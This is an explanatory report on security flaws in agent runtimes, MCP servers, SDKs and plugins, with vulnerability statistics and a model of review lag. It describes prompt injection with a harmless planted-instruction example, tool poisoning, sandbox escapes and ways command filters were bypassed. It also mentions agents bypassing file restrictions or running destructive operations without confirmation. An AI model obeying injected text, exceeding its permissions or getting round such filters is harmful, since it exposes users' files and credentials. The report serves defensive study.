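# Security of the Software Around AI Models: Plugins, SDKs and Agent Runtimes That Change Faster Than Review

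## What surrounds an AI model, and how its flaws are found and fixed

An AI language model turns text into text and cannot open a file, run a program or send a message on its own. An AI system that repairs a bug or books a flight combines a model with a lot of ordinary software, which assembles the model's input and acts on its output. That software includes coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, code libraries for building similar products, and add-ons from many outside developers. Any of this software can contain mistakes that let an attacker in, and its developers keep changing it.

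An agent is a model together with software that lets it take actions over many steps. The central program in that software, the agent runtime, builds the prompt (the text sent to the model), reads the reply, runs the tools the reply requests and checks permissions. Some companies call the runtime a "harness"; in Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Developers building their own agents usually start from an SDK or framework, a code library that connects a model to their program.

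Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, distinguish runtimes from libraries by who sets a program's privileges (what the operating system allows it to read, change or run). A developer who imports a library decides what the finished program can access. A runtime for end users comes as a finished program and runs with the full privileges of whoever launches it. The distinction is less clear in practice. The SDK described in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* includes a copy of Claude Code, so a developer who imports that library also gets a whole runtime.

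### One request, from start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses an example to explain what OpenAI's runtime does. In it, a developer starts Codex from a terminal in a project folder and asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README file.

The runtime first adds other text around the request. This includes Codex's general instructions and a list of tools with descriptions, covering a shell tool for running commands, a planning tool, web search and any tools the user has connected. It also includes the permission rules, any instructions from the user or the project, and a note of the current folder. Project instructions usually live in an instruction file, a plain text file called AGENTS.md for Codex and several other agents and CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. InfoQ (2026) lists AGENTS.md among the inputs to Codex's prompt. Every item has a role that sets how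 much weight it should have. The roles, in descending order, are system, developer, user and assistant. Codex gives project instructions the "user" role, the same as the sentence the developer typed, although anyone who can edit the project can edit the file. The runtime runs under the developer's account and can read whatever the developer can read.

Codex then sends the prompt to a server where the model runs. The model has no privileges on the developer's machine. Its reply is either a final message or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments. In Bolin's example, the reply is a call to the shell tool with a command to print the README, but the command has not yet run on the developer's machine.

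The runtime now has to decide whether to run the command, and products do this differently. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Manual mode prompts the user before it edits files or runs most commands. In Auto mode, the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor, a second model classifies actions and blocks those it rates unsafe. Both modes check only whether an action may start. A shell command that the user approves in Manual mode can still write anywhere the user's account can, unless the user has also turned on a sandbox, which makes the operating system confine the command. Codex describes its sandbox to the model in the prompt, but that sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from elsewhere must supply their own limits.

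If the check passes, the runtime starts the command as a new process under the developer's account, which usually holds the developer's saved passwords, access keys and source code. The runtime appends the output, here the text of the README, to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times for one request, until a reply contains no tool call. By then the prompt is one long run of text that contains both the developer's words and the contents of every file and page the agent has read.

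Zhang and colleagues split the runtime into seven components: prompt builder, parser, tool dispatcher, skill loader, memory writer, network client and permission gate. In the local agents they describe, all seven run with the same privileges, so no internal boundary stops a fault in one from affecting the others.

### The Model Context Protocol

Agents can call many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Before it existed, connecting five AI applications to ten services could mean writing fifty connectors. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 as an open standard, so that each application and each service would need only one connector. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and that December Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation.

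The fifth version of the specification came out on July 28, 2026. It made every request self-contained, whereas earlier versions had kept a running session between client and server. Before the release, the maintainers warned of breaking changes and announced a formal policy for retiring old features in the future (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Some working servers and clients therefore needed new code. A lot of software depends on this standard. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million SDK downloads a month, four times as many as earlier in the year. Automated builds download the same libraries repeatedly, so the figure doesn't show how many users there are.

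In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Code. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the same machine or on the internet. The host creates a separate client to exchange messages with each server. A weather server, for instance, might offer a single tool that fetches a forecast. The server describes the tool in ordinary language, and the host passes that description to the model. When the model's output includes a call to the tool, the client sends the call to the server and brings back the result. Claude Code at first puts only the tool names and the server's general instructions into the prompt, then loads full descriptions on demand. A server can also change its list of tools during a conversation.

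The designers meant servers to see neither the whole conversation nor one another. This limits what the host sends to a server, but not what a local server reads from the disk, because a local server is a program on the user's machine. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises client developers to warn users that local servers run with the same privileges as the client. It requires a consent dialog that shows the exact command before a one-click installation, but only recommends a sandbox.

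### Plugins, skills and extensions

Add-ons include skills, plugins and extensions. A skill is a set of written instructions that the runtime loads into the prompt when a task requires it. A plugin for Claude Code can bundle skills with MCP servers, scripts and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. An extension adds code to an editor such as Microsoft's VS Code.

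People mostly get these from marketplaces, which are run in different ways. A Claude Code marketplace is a file that lists plugins and where to fetch each one, and anyone with a code repository can host one. Anthropic's official marketplace comes preregistered, and users add any others themselves. Microsoft runs a single large marketplace for VS Code. According to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, the company scans each new extension and update with several antivirus engines before publication, and runs extensions in an isolated virtual machine to observe their behaviour. When Microsoft confirms that an extension is malicious, VS Code uninstalls it from users' machines. In the first months of 2025, Microsoft reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code and removed 110 (Microsoft, 2025).

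None of these checks reduces what an add-on can access once it is running. Desktop operating systems grant most access to user accounts, and a program started by another program normally runs under the same account. A VS Code extension can therefore do anything VS Code can do, including reading files, making network requests and starting other programs. The software company Red Hat (2026) says that Claude Code plugins inherit access in the same way, and adds that the user's consent does not extend to each later step. A skill can invoke a command that runs a script that contacts an MCP server, although the user agreed only to the installation.

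Developers put up with this because the ability to run its user's build tools and tests makes a coding agent useful. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* presents access to any command the user could run as a feature. An add-on with much less access would often fail at the job people install it for.

### Prompt injection and supply-chain attacks

Two kinds of attack recur in the evidence on this software. In a prompt injection, text from an untrusted source reaches the model, which follows it as if it were an instruction from the user. For example, a developer might ask an agent to summarise a web page about sourdough that contains a sentence asking any AI reader to finish with a rhyme about ducks. The injection works if the agent adds the rhyme. The page is only material to summarise, but nothing in the prompt forces the model to treat it that way. Roles assign weight to text, but how a model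 responds to them depends on its training, whereas the operating system enforces file permissions. In the second kind of attack, which researchers call tool poisoning, somebody places such text in a tool's description or output.

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they install or update from a source they trust, and it doesn't need an AI model. For example, a prankster could get into the account that publishes a popular date-printing library and release a version that prints every date in green. Everyone who updated would get green dates just by keeping their software current. The attack would work because the publisher didn't control who could release a new version, and nobody compared that version with the old one before running it.

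A skill can carry both attacks at once, since an ordinary update delivers text straight into the prompt.

### The life of a vulnerability

Mistakes by well-meaning authors can cause plenty of damage. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software was meant to prevent. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) documents two in mcp-server-git, Anthropic's MCP server for the version-control program Git.

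A vulnerability starts when someone writes code without a necessary check. In mcp-server-git, some tools passed their arguments directly to Git's command line, so a crafted argument could do more than the tool was supposed to allow, a flaw known as command injection. The server also did not properly check that a requested path stayed inside the one repository the user had permitted, a flaw known as path traversal. An attacker could exploit the first flaw without operating the agent, by using a prompt injection to influence the tool's arguments.

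A researcher, a user, a scanning program or an attacker then finds the flaw. If attackers use it before a fix exists, it is called a zero-day. A well-meaning finder normally reports it privately, which is why Red Hat urges plugin maintainers to publish a security contact. The finder and maintainer often agree on a date for making the flaw public, and ninety days is a common limit. The maintainer can also reply that the behaviour is intended, as Anthropic did with one report about a plugin, according to Red Hat. This can leave a disputed weakness with no fix and no entry in any database.

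If the maintainers accept the report, they reproduce the flaw, change the code and release a new version. Version 2025.12.17 of mcp-server-git fixed both flaws by cleaning the arguments and checking paths against the permitted repository before acting. In an open-source project the corrected code is public, so anyone can compare it with the old code and work out what was wrong, sometimes before most users have heard about the update.

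The public notices come in two main forms. A security advisory is a statement by a project or vendor that describes a vulnerability and the affected versions. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is an entry in a shared international list, with a unique number such as CVE-2025-68144 for the command injection above. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, and they can reserve one before publishing any details or reject an entry later. Many flaws have both, but an advisory may have no CVE number, so counts of the two can differ a great deal for the same software.

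Most records also carry a severity rating, usually a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attacker must log in or get the victim to click something, and how much the attacker could then read, alter or shut down. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated High, and scores of 9.0 or above are rated Critical. A flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects MCP clients to remote servers, scored 9.6 in July 2025 because a malicious server could run commands on the user's machine. The base score doesn't account for how many people use the software or whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. Two scorers can also rate the same flaw differently.

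A fix doesn't protect users until they install it. For Claude Code plugins, Anthropic turns automatic updates on by default for most of its official marketplaces and off for community and third-party ones. An open session keeps the plugin versions it started with until the user reloads. One shell command with "update" in its name refreshes only the marketplace's listing, not the installed plugins. Fixes for flaws in an SDK, such as the two that He et al. describe in MCP's TypeScript SDK, take longer to reach users. The developers of each product that contains the SDK must first adopt the corrected version and release their own update, which users must then install.

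Some organisations hold updates back. Version pinning keeps an installation on one exact, reviewed version, and a waiting period delays the installation of each new release by a set time. Both give people a chance to notice a malicious release, but they also leave known flaws in place for longer.

### What a security review does

A review does not always include a security audit. Anthropic checks MCP servers against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but says it does not audit the security of any of them.

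A proper review starts with what the tool can reach. Zhang and colleagues ask three questions wherever outside data enters a runtime: what an attacker could control in that data, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands in between. The reviewer then reads the code at those points. Red Hat recommends that a second person read every change to an existing tool, trust the code over the author's description, and pay special attention to anything that handles credentials, opens a network connection or alters the publishing process. A review should also cover who can publish a release, because reading the source carefully offers little protection if an attacker can replace it using one stolen account.

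Scanning programs find some flaws automatically. Some look for dangerous patterns in code, others look for passwords left in files by accident, and others compare the libraries a tool depends on with lists of known vulnerabilities. Red Hat notes that somebody still has to understand the findings and discard the false alarms. Scanners also miss many flaws. Zhang and colleagues tested two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, on 217 published flaws in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on users' own computers. With existing security rules, Semgrep caught 21.7% of the flaws and CodeQL caught 13.8%. Custom rules for agent software caught many more, but their warnings took a lot of manual sorting.

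Code scanners don't help with skill files, because a harmful instruction in one looks like any other sentence. Red Hat advises reading these files as if they were programs with full permissions, and checking whether the skill's stated purpose requires every file or address they mention.

All of this applies only to the version the reviewer examined, so the next release needs its own review, at least of what changed. A remote MCP server may have no release to examine, because its operator can change what the server returns without changing the user's or the plugin author's files.

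## The reasoning: why surrounding software might be more exposed, and why review falls behind

The argument that an agent's software is more exposed than its model starts from how agents work, and someone could make it without having seen a single attack. It has four premises:

1. The runtime can use the user's shell, files and saved credentials.
2. Every part of the runtime has the same privileges.
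3. The runtime takes in text from many outside sources.
4. An ordinary coding error in the runtime therefore leads directly to a privileged action.

This is roughly the position of Zhang and colleagues, who studied OpenClaw. Some of it holds up better than the rest.

### How well the premises hold

A coding agent on a developer's own machine runs under the developer's account, so its access is hard to dispute. An agent on a rented machine with no saved passwords would expose much less if compromised.

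The claim that every part of the runtime has equal privileges is shakier, because many agents do have internal boundaries. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes a gateway that passes messages, a separate process that runs commands on the user's machine, and a Docker container (a closed-off environment) that can confine the agent's tools. But OpenClaw passed the container's settings to Docker without checking them, including settings that would have let a program inside the container take over the host machine. Until a fix added 691 lines and removed six, the isolation came entirely from Docker's defaults.

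A working sandbox can also protect against less than it seems to. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) raises the case of a program outside the sandbox that reads the agent's output. For instance, an agent might write a settings file into the project, which its sandbox permits, and an editor outside the sandbox might then load that file with the developer's full privileges.

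The range of outside text is, if anything, wider than developers expect. OpenClaw accepts messages from 15 platforms and treats the text of an installed skill as if the operator had written it. Suwansathit and colleagues also found four advisories in which text that nobody had thought of as a possible instruction ended up in the prompt: Slack channel details, headers from an error log, the names of linked resources, and folder names.

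An ordinary coding error can lead to a privileged action, but not always directly. Of the 446 OpenClaw advisories that Zhang and colleagues analysed, 12 were rated critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. About two-thirds were therefore medium or low, which usually means the attacker needs some access first or gains only a little. However, Suwansathit and colleagues show that three flaws in OpenClaw, none rated critical, together opened a route from a model's tool call to running commands on the user's machine. Two parts of OpenClaw connected to any address a caller supplied, without checking it, and sent an access token there. Another part let anyone with that token rewrite the list of approved commands.

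SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) suggests that OpenClaw isn't unusual, despite its very fast growth. The security company Adversa AI examined 11 popular agents and, in ten of them, could bypass the filter meant to stop dangerous commands. The filter inspected a command as text, but the shell rewrites that text before running it, so the command that ran could differ from the one the agent had approved. The other agent, Continue, blocked every bypass that Adversa tried, so developers can avoid the mistake.

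### Five places where a check can be missing

Zhang and colleagues make the argument more precise with STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist that sorts threats into six types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They diagrammed how data moves through OpenClaw, marked the trust boundaries, where outside data meets a privileged operation, and considered all six threats at each one. They dropped repudiation, which concerns audit logs, and most denial of service, which rarely shows up in source code. They split tampering in two, because cleaning the text that enters a prompt does not clean the arguments the model later outputs. This left five boundaries, each with a yes/no question for the runtime.

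| Boundary | STRIDE threat | Question | Example of a missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text entering the prompt or memory | Tampering | Is this text safe to put among trusted instructions? | A folder name goes into the system prompt uncleaned |
| Arguments passed to something that runs them | Tampering | Is this argument safe to execute? | The runtime builds a shell command from unchecked text |
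| Actions on files and other resources | Elevation of privilege | Does this action stay within its sandbox, path and size limit? | The runtime checks a file path but not the shortcut it leads through |
| Data leaving the runtime | Information disclosure | Is this URL, log line or error message safe to send? | An error message contains a secret |
| Callers reaching a function | Spoofing | Is this caller allowed to use this function? | A function accepts requests without checking who sent them |

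An auditor classifies a flaw by going down the list and stopping at the first place where the missing check belongs. If an untrusted header ends up in a log, the flaw falls under data leaving the runtime, because the fix goes where the program writes the log.

Of the five questions, only the one about text entering the prompt concerns what the model reads. Ordinary code has to handle the other four, whichever model is in use. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attackers could exploit even an agent that refused every dangerous prompt. Their conclusion is sound, but two of their three examples don't support it very well, because they involve text that reaches the model: a folder name in the system prompt and a header in a log that the agent later reads. The third, a Telegram address that leaks through an error message, doesn't depend on the model.

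Suwansathit and colleagues describe a clearer case. OpenClaw's adapter for the chat service Nextcloud Talk kept a list of people allowed to give the agent orders, but it accepted a match on display name, which any user can change. Anyone who took a permitted person's name could therefore give the agent orders. Even a model that resisted every injection would carry out those orders, because the runtime presented them as coming from an authorised user. Thirteen advisories describe this mistake across OpenClaw's messaging adapters. The project's own tests for the Telegram adapter had confirmed that matching by username worked.

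### Three meanings of "more exposed"

Calling one part of an agent "more exposed" can mean that it has more ways in, that an attacker could do more damage once in, or that it has more known flaws. A program can be more exposed in one of these senses and less in another. A chatbot that reads any web page but can only reply with text has many ways in, but an attacker could do little damage through it. A small program that stores a company's passwords and takes requests from one colleague has only one way in, but an attacker who got in could steal the passwords. The number of flaws that public databases list for either program can't be inferred from these descriptions, because it also depends on how many people have looked for them.

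OpenClaw's own record shows the same split. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 advisories by component. The gateway had 121 (25.7%), while the context window, meaning everything the model reads during a session, had 11 (2.3%). The context window probably has the most ways in for an attacker, even though its few known flaws make it look like one of the safest parts of the system. Anthropic writes that any web page, embedded document, advertisement or script a browser agent encounters could carry malicious instructions.

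Counting advisories will also almost always make the software look worse than the model, because advisories list affected versions of a program. A model's general tendency to follow planted instructions doesn't fit that format, and nobody files a new advisory for each new wording that works. Even the advisories about the context window mostly concern runtime code that let outside text into the prompt. The ranking among components is unstable too. The command filter led with 46 of 190 advisories in February 2026 but had dropped to third by April.

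The damage an attack can do depends mostly on the agent's tools. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) notes that a browser agent becomes a higher-value target as it does more for its user. A flaw in the runtime's permission check can be worse than an injection, because it lets an attacker bypass the check that a misled model's tool calls still have to pass. A rule that forbids a tool call applies whatever the model outputs, so Suwansathit and colleagues go too far when they argue that a successful injection can make the runtime's policy irrelevant. But among the calls it allows, the policy doesn't distinguish those that serve the user from those that serve the attacker.

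### The reply: the weakness is in the model

Many security researchers would blame the model rather than the software around it. In their view, prompt injection is a weakness of models that no patch removes, and a harmless runtime becomes dangerous only because the model follows an attacker's instructions.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is harder to prevent. In an SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this by fixing the structure of the query before they add the visitor's text, so the database can't treat that text as a command. They can't separate commands from text this way in a language model, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C compares the model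 to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the list is the same whether the token came from the developer or from a stranger. Suppose somebody tries to work out from the model's internal numbers whether a piece of text was trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

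½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of numbers are. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. At 0 the best guess is a coin toss, at 0.9 it is wrong 5% of the time, and only at 1 is it never wrong. Pant and colleagues add that there are endless ways to re-encode the same text and that training can cover only some of them. They conclude that no method working purely inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

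The word "perfect" matters a lot here, since an error rate above zero could still be tiny. The overlap is obvious for single tokens, but Pant and colleagues assume it deeper in the model, where context has changed the numbers. Their theorem also does not cover systems in which a separate program decides whether a tool call may run.

The measurements do show that models fail when attackers keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where the attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. A 63% success rate is bad for something that guards a shell, but the paper's description of the rise as a climb towards certainty is a bit strong. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred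 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so some of the test cases must have been much harder to break than others.

OpenAI has called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025). Defenses can still help. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against browser agents running Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios, a figure taken from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in July. If the scenarios were a random sample, zero out of 129 would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. A month later, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, passed on a researcher's report of an attack on Claude Code's Auto mode that worked 80% of the time.

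The reply is right that no patch removes the weakness, at least for now, but wrong that the runtime is harmless unless the model can be manipulated, as the display-name flaw shows. Even the people who blame the model mostly look to the software for a remedy. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, and likes the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that rule, an agent reading a stranger's email would have only the tools its owner would give the stranger.

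Experiments can separate the two explanations by changing only the model or only the software, as researchers have done with malicious tools. If a runtime with all five checks still did harm through permitted calls, and a better model stopped it, the model would be the weak part. The weakness would be in the software if attacks worked even when the model ignored every injection, or if they stopped when only the software changed.

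Anthropic has published figures that come close to this comparison. It tested four models in its Chrome extension against an internal attacker. Without safeguards, the attacker's success rate ranged from 13.8% for the weakest models to 8.0% for Opus 4.5. Adding improved safeguards to Opus 4.5 cut the rate to 1.4%, a proportionally much larger drop than moving from the weakest model to the strongest. The original safeguards had only cut it to 7.6%, so the benefit depends on how good the safeguards are. Safeguards can also include another AI model, so these results aren't clean evidence about ordinary code.

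Narisetty and colleagues ran a cleaner but small test. They added Progent, a program that checks each tool call against fixed rules, to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. The average attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote by hand to get around Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They used a weak model and a single attack template, and they leave open whether a stronger, automatically optimised attack would get past Progent.

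The success of prompt injection also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment without safeguards. In a system where the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An injection rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and a rate quoted for the model alone is incomplete.

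### The arithmetic of review lag

Even a perfect reviewer takes time, and new versions come out during the review. Suppose a team does one review at a time, each review takes R days, and a release comes out every T days, with T shorter than R. Whenever the team finishes a review, it starts on the newest release. On average, R/T new versions come out during each review, and the team will review only one of them.

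If the team starts on a version the day it comes out, that version is R days old when the team approves it. Users then stay on it until the next approval, another R days later, by which time it is 2R days old. The approved version in use is always between R and 2R days old. (If releases and reviews don't line up, the team may start on a version that is already up to T days old, which adds up to T days to both ends.)

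If a review takes ten days and a new version is released every two days, the team reviews one version in five. Users who wait for reviewed versions run software that is 10 to 20 days old and five to ten releases behind. Those who install every release immediately never run a reviewed version, because each release is replaced after two days, eight days before any review of it would finish.

The age of the approved version doesn't depend on T. If the developers released the same changes in one batch every ten days, the team would review every version, and the approved one would still be between 10 and 20 days old. Reviewing one version in five is therefore less bad than it sounds. A full review covers all the code in the version under review, including whatever remains from the four skipped versions. The skipped versions matter mainly to the people who installed them.

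Reviewing only the changes lets the team keep up if it can read each release's changes before the next release, two days later. If they take one day to read, the team can review every version and keep its users on software that is between one and three days old. If they take three days, the team falls another day behind with every release and approves the fifteenth, about a month in, 17 days after its release. Reading several releases together saves time only if later changes replace earlier ones or if each review has some fixed overhead. Without such savings, four releases' worth of changes would take 12 days to read, longer than a full ten-day review.

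So the number of releases matters less than whether the team can review changes as fast as developers make them. *AI coding tools exploded in 2025* (Lazzaro, 2025) quotes Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike as saying that AI coding tools produce hundreds of lines in minutes. A colleague doubted whether companies could secure software as fast as they now build it. Both work for a company that sells security, and neither gave a measurement. OpenClaw's maintainers, however, did build up a backlog. Researchers filed 73 advisories between January 31 and February 16, 2026, and another 150 arrived by the end of February, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first batch.

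These results depend on several assumptions. Five teams working in parallel could review every version in the ten-day example, but each approval would still come ten days after release, so extra staff increase coverage much more than they shorten the delay. If a team rejects a version, users stay on the old one for another ten days, until it is 30 days old. Reading only the changes works best when each flaw is contained in a single change. The OpenClaw flaws that combined into a full attack were in different parts of the program, and each part relied on an assumption about the others that seemed reasonable on its own.

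Scanning programs shorten a review only if people can check the warnings they produce. Zhang and colleagues ran Semgrep with their custom rules on OpenClaw's current code in June 2026 and got 3,473 warnings. Only three of the 25 they checked matched a real problem. At five minutes per warning, one person would need 36 working days to check them all. All the useful warnings in their samples came from narrow rules, so a team in a hurry could start with the warnings from those rules.

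A release that fixes a dangerous flaw also has to wait like any other. If it comes out just after a ten-day review has started, it waits almost ten days for its own review to begin and another ten for approval. A team that wants its users to have the fix sooner has to interrupt the current review or let the release through unreviewed, so a review policy also needs rules for when to install a release at once and when to wait.

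## Published vulnerabilities and scans of servers and code

We can check these arguments against public vulnerability records, since each one documents a specific mistake in a program. Researchers have also scanned servers, source code and marketplaces for unreported flaws. Several of the alarming percentages from this work mean much less than they seem to.

### CVE records for MCP

He et al. searched the CVE database for records from January 2025 to February 2026 that mentioned "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" and found 119. Most had nothing to do with AI, because "MCP" is also a common abbreviation in chip packaging, Linux drivers, industrial control systems and healthcare. The researchers then narrowed the list in stages.

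| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 119 |
| Remove duplicates and reserved or rejected entries | 108 |
| Keep records where MCP means the Model Context Protocol | 36 |
| Keep flaws in a specific server, client, SDK or platform | 28 |
| Remove incomplete or unconfirmed records | 24 |

A count of the raw search results would have been five times too high. To check the filter, two researchers rechecked 30 of the excluded records and reported 96.7% agreement. This could only reveal MCP flaws that the filter had wrongly removed, not flaws that were missing for other reasons. The final list omits the mcp-remote flaw that scored 9.6 and a critical flaw in MCP Inspector, an official developer tool, although the paper refers to both. The claim that the dataset retains all known high-severity cases therefore can't be right.

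Fourteen of the 24 flaws are Critical, seven High, two Medium and one Low. The top two bands therefore hold 87.5% of them, compared with about a third for OpenClaw. He et al. suggest that MCP flaws are severe because the servers often have privileged access to files, databases and online services. But people may also be more likely to request a CVE number for a serious flaw, while a project's own advisories include many minor ones. The records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

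The most common types are command injection (seven), path traversal (five) and remote code execution (four), in which an attacker gets a program to run the attacker's own code. The paper's list of individual records shows where they occur:

| Type of flaw | Servers | Clients | SDKs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection or remote code execution | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Path traversal | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 2 | 3 |
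| Total | 11 | 8 | 5 |

In He and colleagues' list of 24 records, eight of the 11 flaws that let an attacker run commands or code are in clients and SDKs. This contradicts their claim that injection flaws are typical of servers, while clients and SDKs tend to have trouble with authentication and configuration. Only path traversal is confined to servers. With so few records, a handful of new ones could change the pattern again.

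The root causes are less evenly distributed. Eighteen of the 24 flaws involve input that the software didn't check properly, four involve weak access control and three involve gaps in the MCP specification, with some overlap. In most of the 18, the software executed an argument or opened a file path without checking it first. Arguments and file paths are two of the five boundaries described in the previous section.

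One server-side example is the path traversal in mcp-server-git, which let tool calls reach outside the permitted repository. The missing check is easy to get wrong because many different paths can lead to the same folder. A path can include steps up to a parent folder or follow a symbolic link to another location. The server has to work out the final location before checking that it is inside the permitted folder. If it checks the path only as written, Git may open a different folder from the one that passed the check.

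A flaw in MCP's TypeScript SDK could let a website reach an MCP server running on a visitor's own machine. Developers often run MCP servers locally and assume that only local programs can reach them, but their browser is a local program too, and it runs code from every website they visit. Browsers keep websites apart by name, and the owner of a name decides which machine it points to. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the owner points the name at the visitor's machine after the page has loaded, so the browser treats the local MCP server as part of the same website. The server can prevent this by refusing requests addressed to a name that isn't its own. The SDK left that protection off by default until version 1.24.0, so products built on it could have the flaw even if their developers wrote no networking code.

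The developer only has to visit a web page for this attack to work, so the attacker doesn't need to influence a model. None of the six flaws that He and colleagues examine closely required a new technique, and programmers have known for years how to prevent them all.

### OpenClaw's advisories

The OpenClaw advisories are a much denser record of a single program. The 470 that Suwansathit and colleagues classified cover eleven weeks, from January 31 to April 15, 2026. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, another 150 followed by the end of February, and the remaining 247 came over about six and a half weeks. The rate rose from about four a day to more than twelve, then fell to about five.

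| Part of OpenClaw | Share in February (190 advisories) | Share in April (470 advisories) |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| Messaging adapters | 18.4% | 25.3% |
| Command filter | 24.2% | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch, including files and browser | 21.1% | 14.7% |
| Container | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| Context window | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 0.0% | 1.3% |

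The gateway has the most advisories and the most serious ones, with seven rated Critical and 47 rated High. This fits the reasoning about privileges, since someone who controls the gateway can reach all the other parts.

The command filter produced 77 advisories, many of them from one wrong assumption. Like the filters that Adversa AI bypassed, it relied on a command's text to determine which program would run and with which options. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three ways around the filter, all of which the maintainers fixed between February 22 and 24:

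- The filter and the shell interpreted a line break inside quotation marks differently, so the shell could find a second command where the filter had seen harmless text.
- Some programs pack dozens of tools into one file and choose among them by the first argument. A user who approved a command run through such a file could end up approving the whole file, including the shell inside it.
- Many command-line tools accept shortened option names. The filter blocked a dangerous option by its full name and let the abbreviation through.

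The maintainers treated these as three separate bugs. One fix rejects commands that contain such line breaks, another identifies the tool inside the packed file, and the third expands abbreviations before checking them. All three are sensible, but the next difference between how the filter and the shell interpret a command will be another vulnerability. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend working out what the shell will do and refusing any command the filter can't interpret. MCP servers can avoid the problem more easily by starting the other program directly, without a shell. A general-purpose agent can hardly do that, since people install it to run shell commands.

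Of the 35 advisories for messaging adapters in the February data, 13 are the name-matching flaws described earlier. Ten concern adapters that didn't verify that an incoming message came from the messaging platform. The other 12 involve leaked credentials or unchecked content passed to the agent. One adapter's documentation described skipping message verification as "less secure", though skipping it means accepting forged messages.

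Developers wrote each OpenClaw adapter separately, with no shared code for identifying who had sent a message. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function, audited once, would have prevented all 13 name-matching flaws. If that function had contained the same mistake, however, OpenClaw might have had one advisory instead of 13, even though every adapter would have been just as vulnerable.

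### Security bugs among ordinary bugs

Vulnerability records don't show what share of all bugs are security bugs. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) studied bugs that users had reported publicly for Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They used reports closed by December 12, 2025, and removed duplicates, obsolete reports and user errors by hand, which left 3,864 bugs. Two-thirds were features that didn't work, and only 66 (1.7%) were security bugs.

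| Coding agent | Bugs studied | Security bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2,343 | 37 | 1.6% |
| Codex | 1,192 | 22 | 1.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 329 | 7 | 2.1% |

The security bugs included file restrictions that the agent could bypass and destructive operations that ran without proper confirmation. One report concerned Claude Code's installation instructions, which encouraged users to run commands with administrator privileges.

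The 1.7% figure does not show that these tools are safe. Users notice when a command fails, but a missing permission check usually causes no visible trouble until somebody exploits it. Private reports of serious flaws also never enter a public bug tracker. The shares for the three products are too close, and the counts too small, to rank the products.

The researchers also traced 385 bugs (10.0%) to the AI's logic or behaviour, compared with 826 (21.4%) to problems in connecting with other services and 613 (15.9%) to configuration. The 10% is a poor measure of how often models cause trouble, because the researchers mostly counted a model's wrong answers as a bug only when they formed a consistent pattern, and they note that users rarely report one-off errors.

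### MCP servers on the internet

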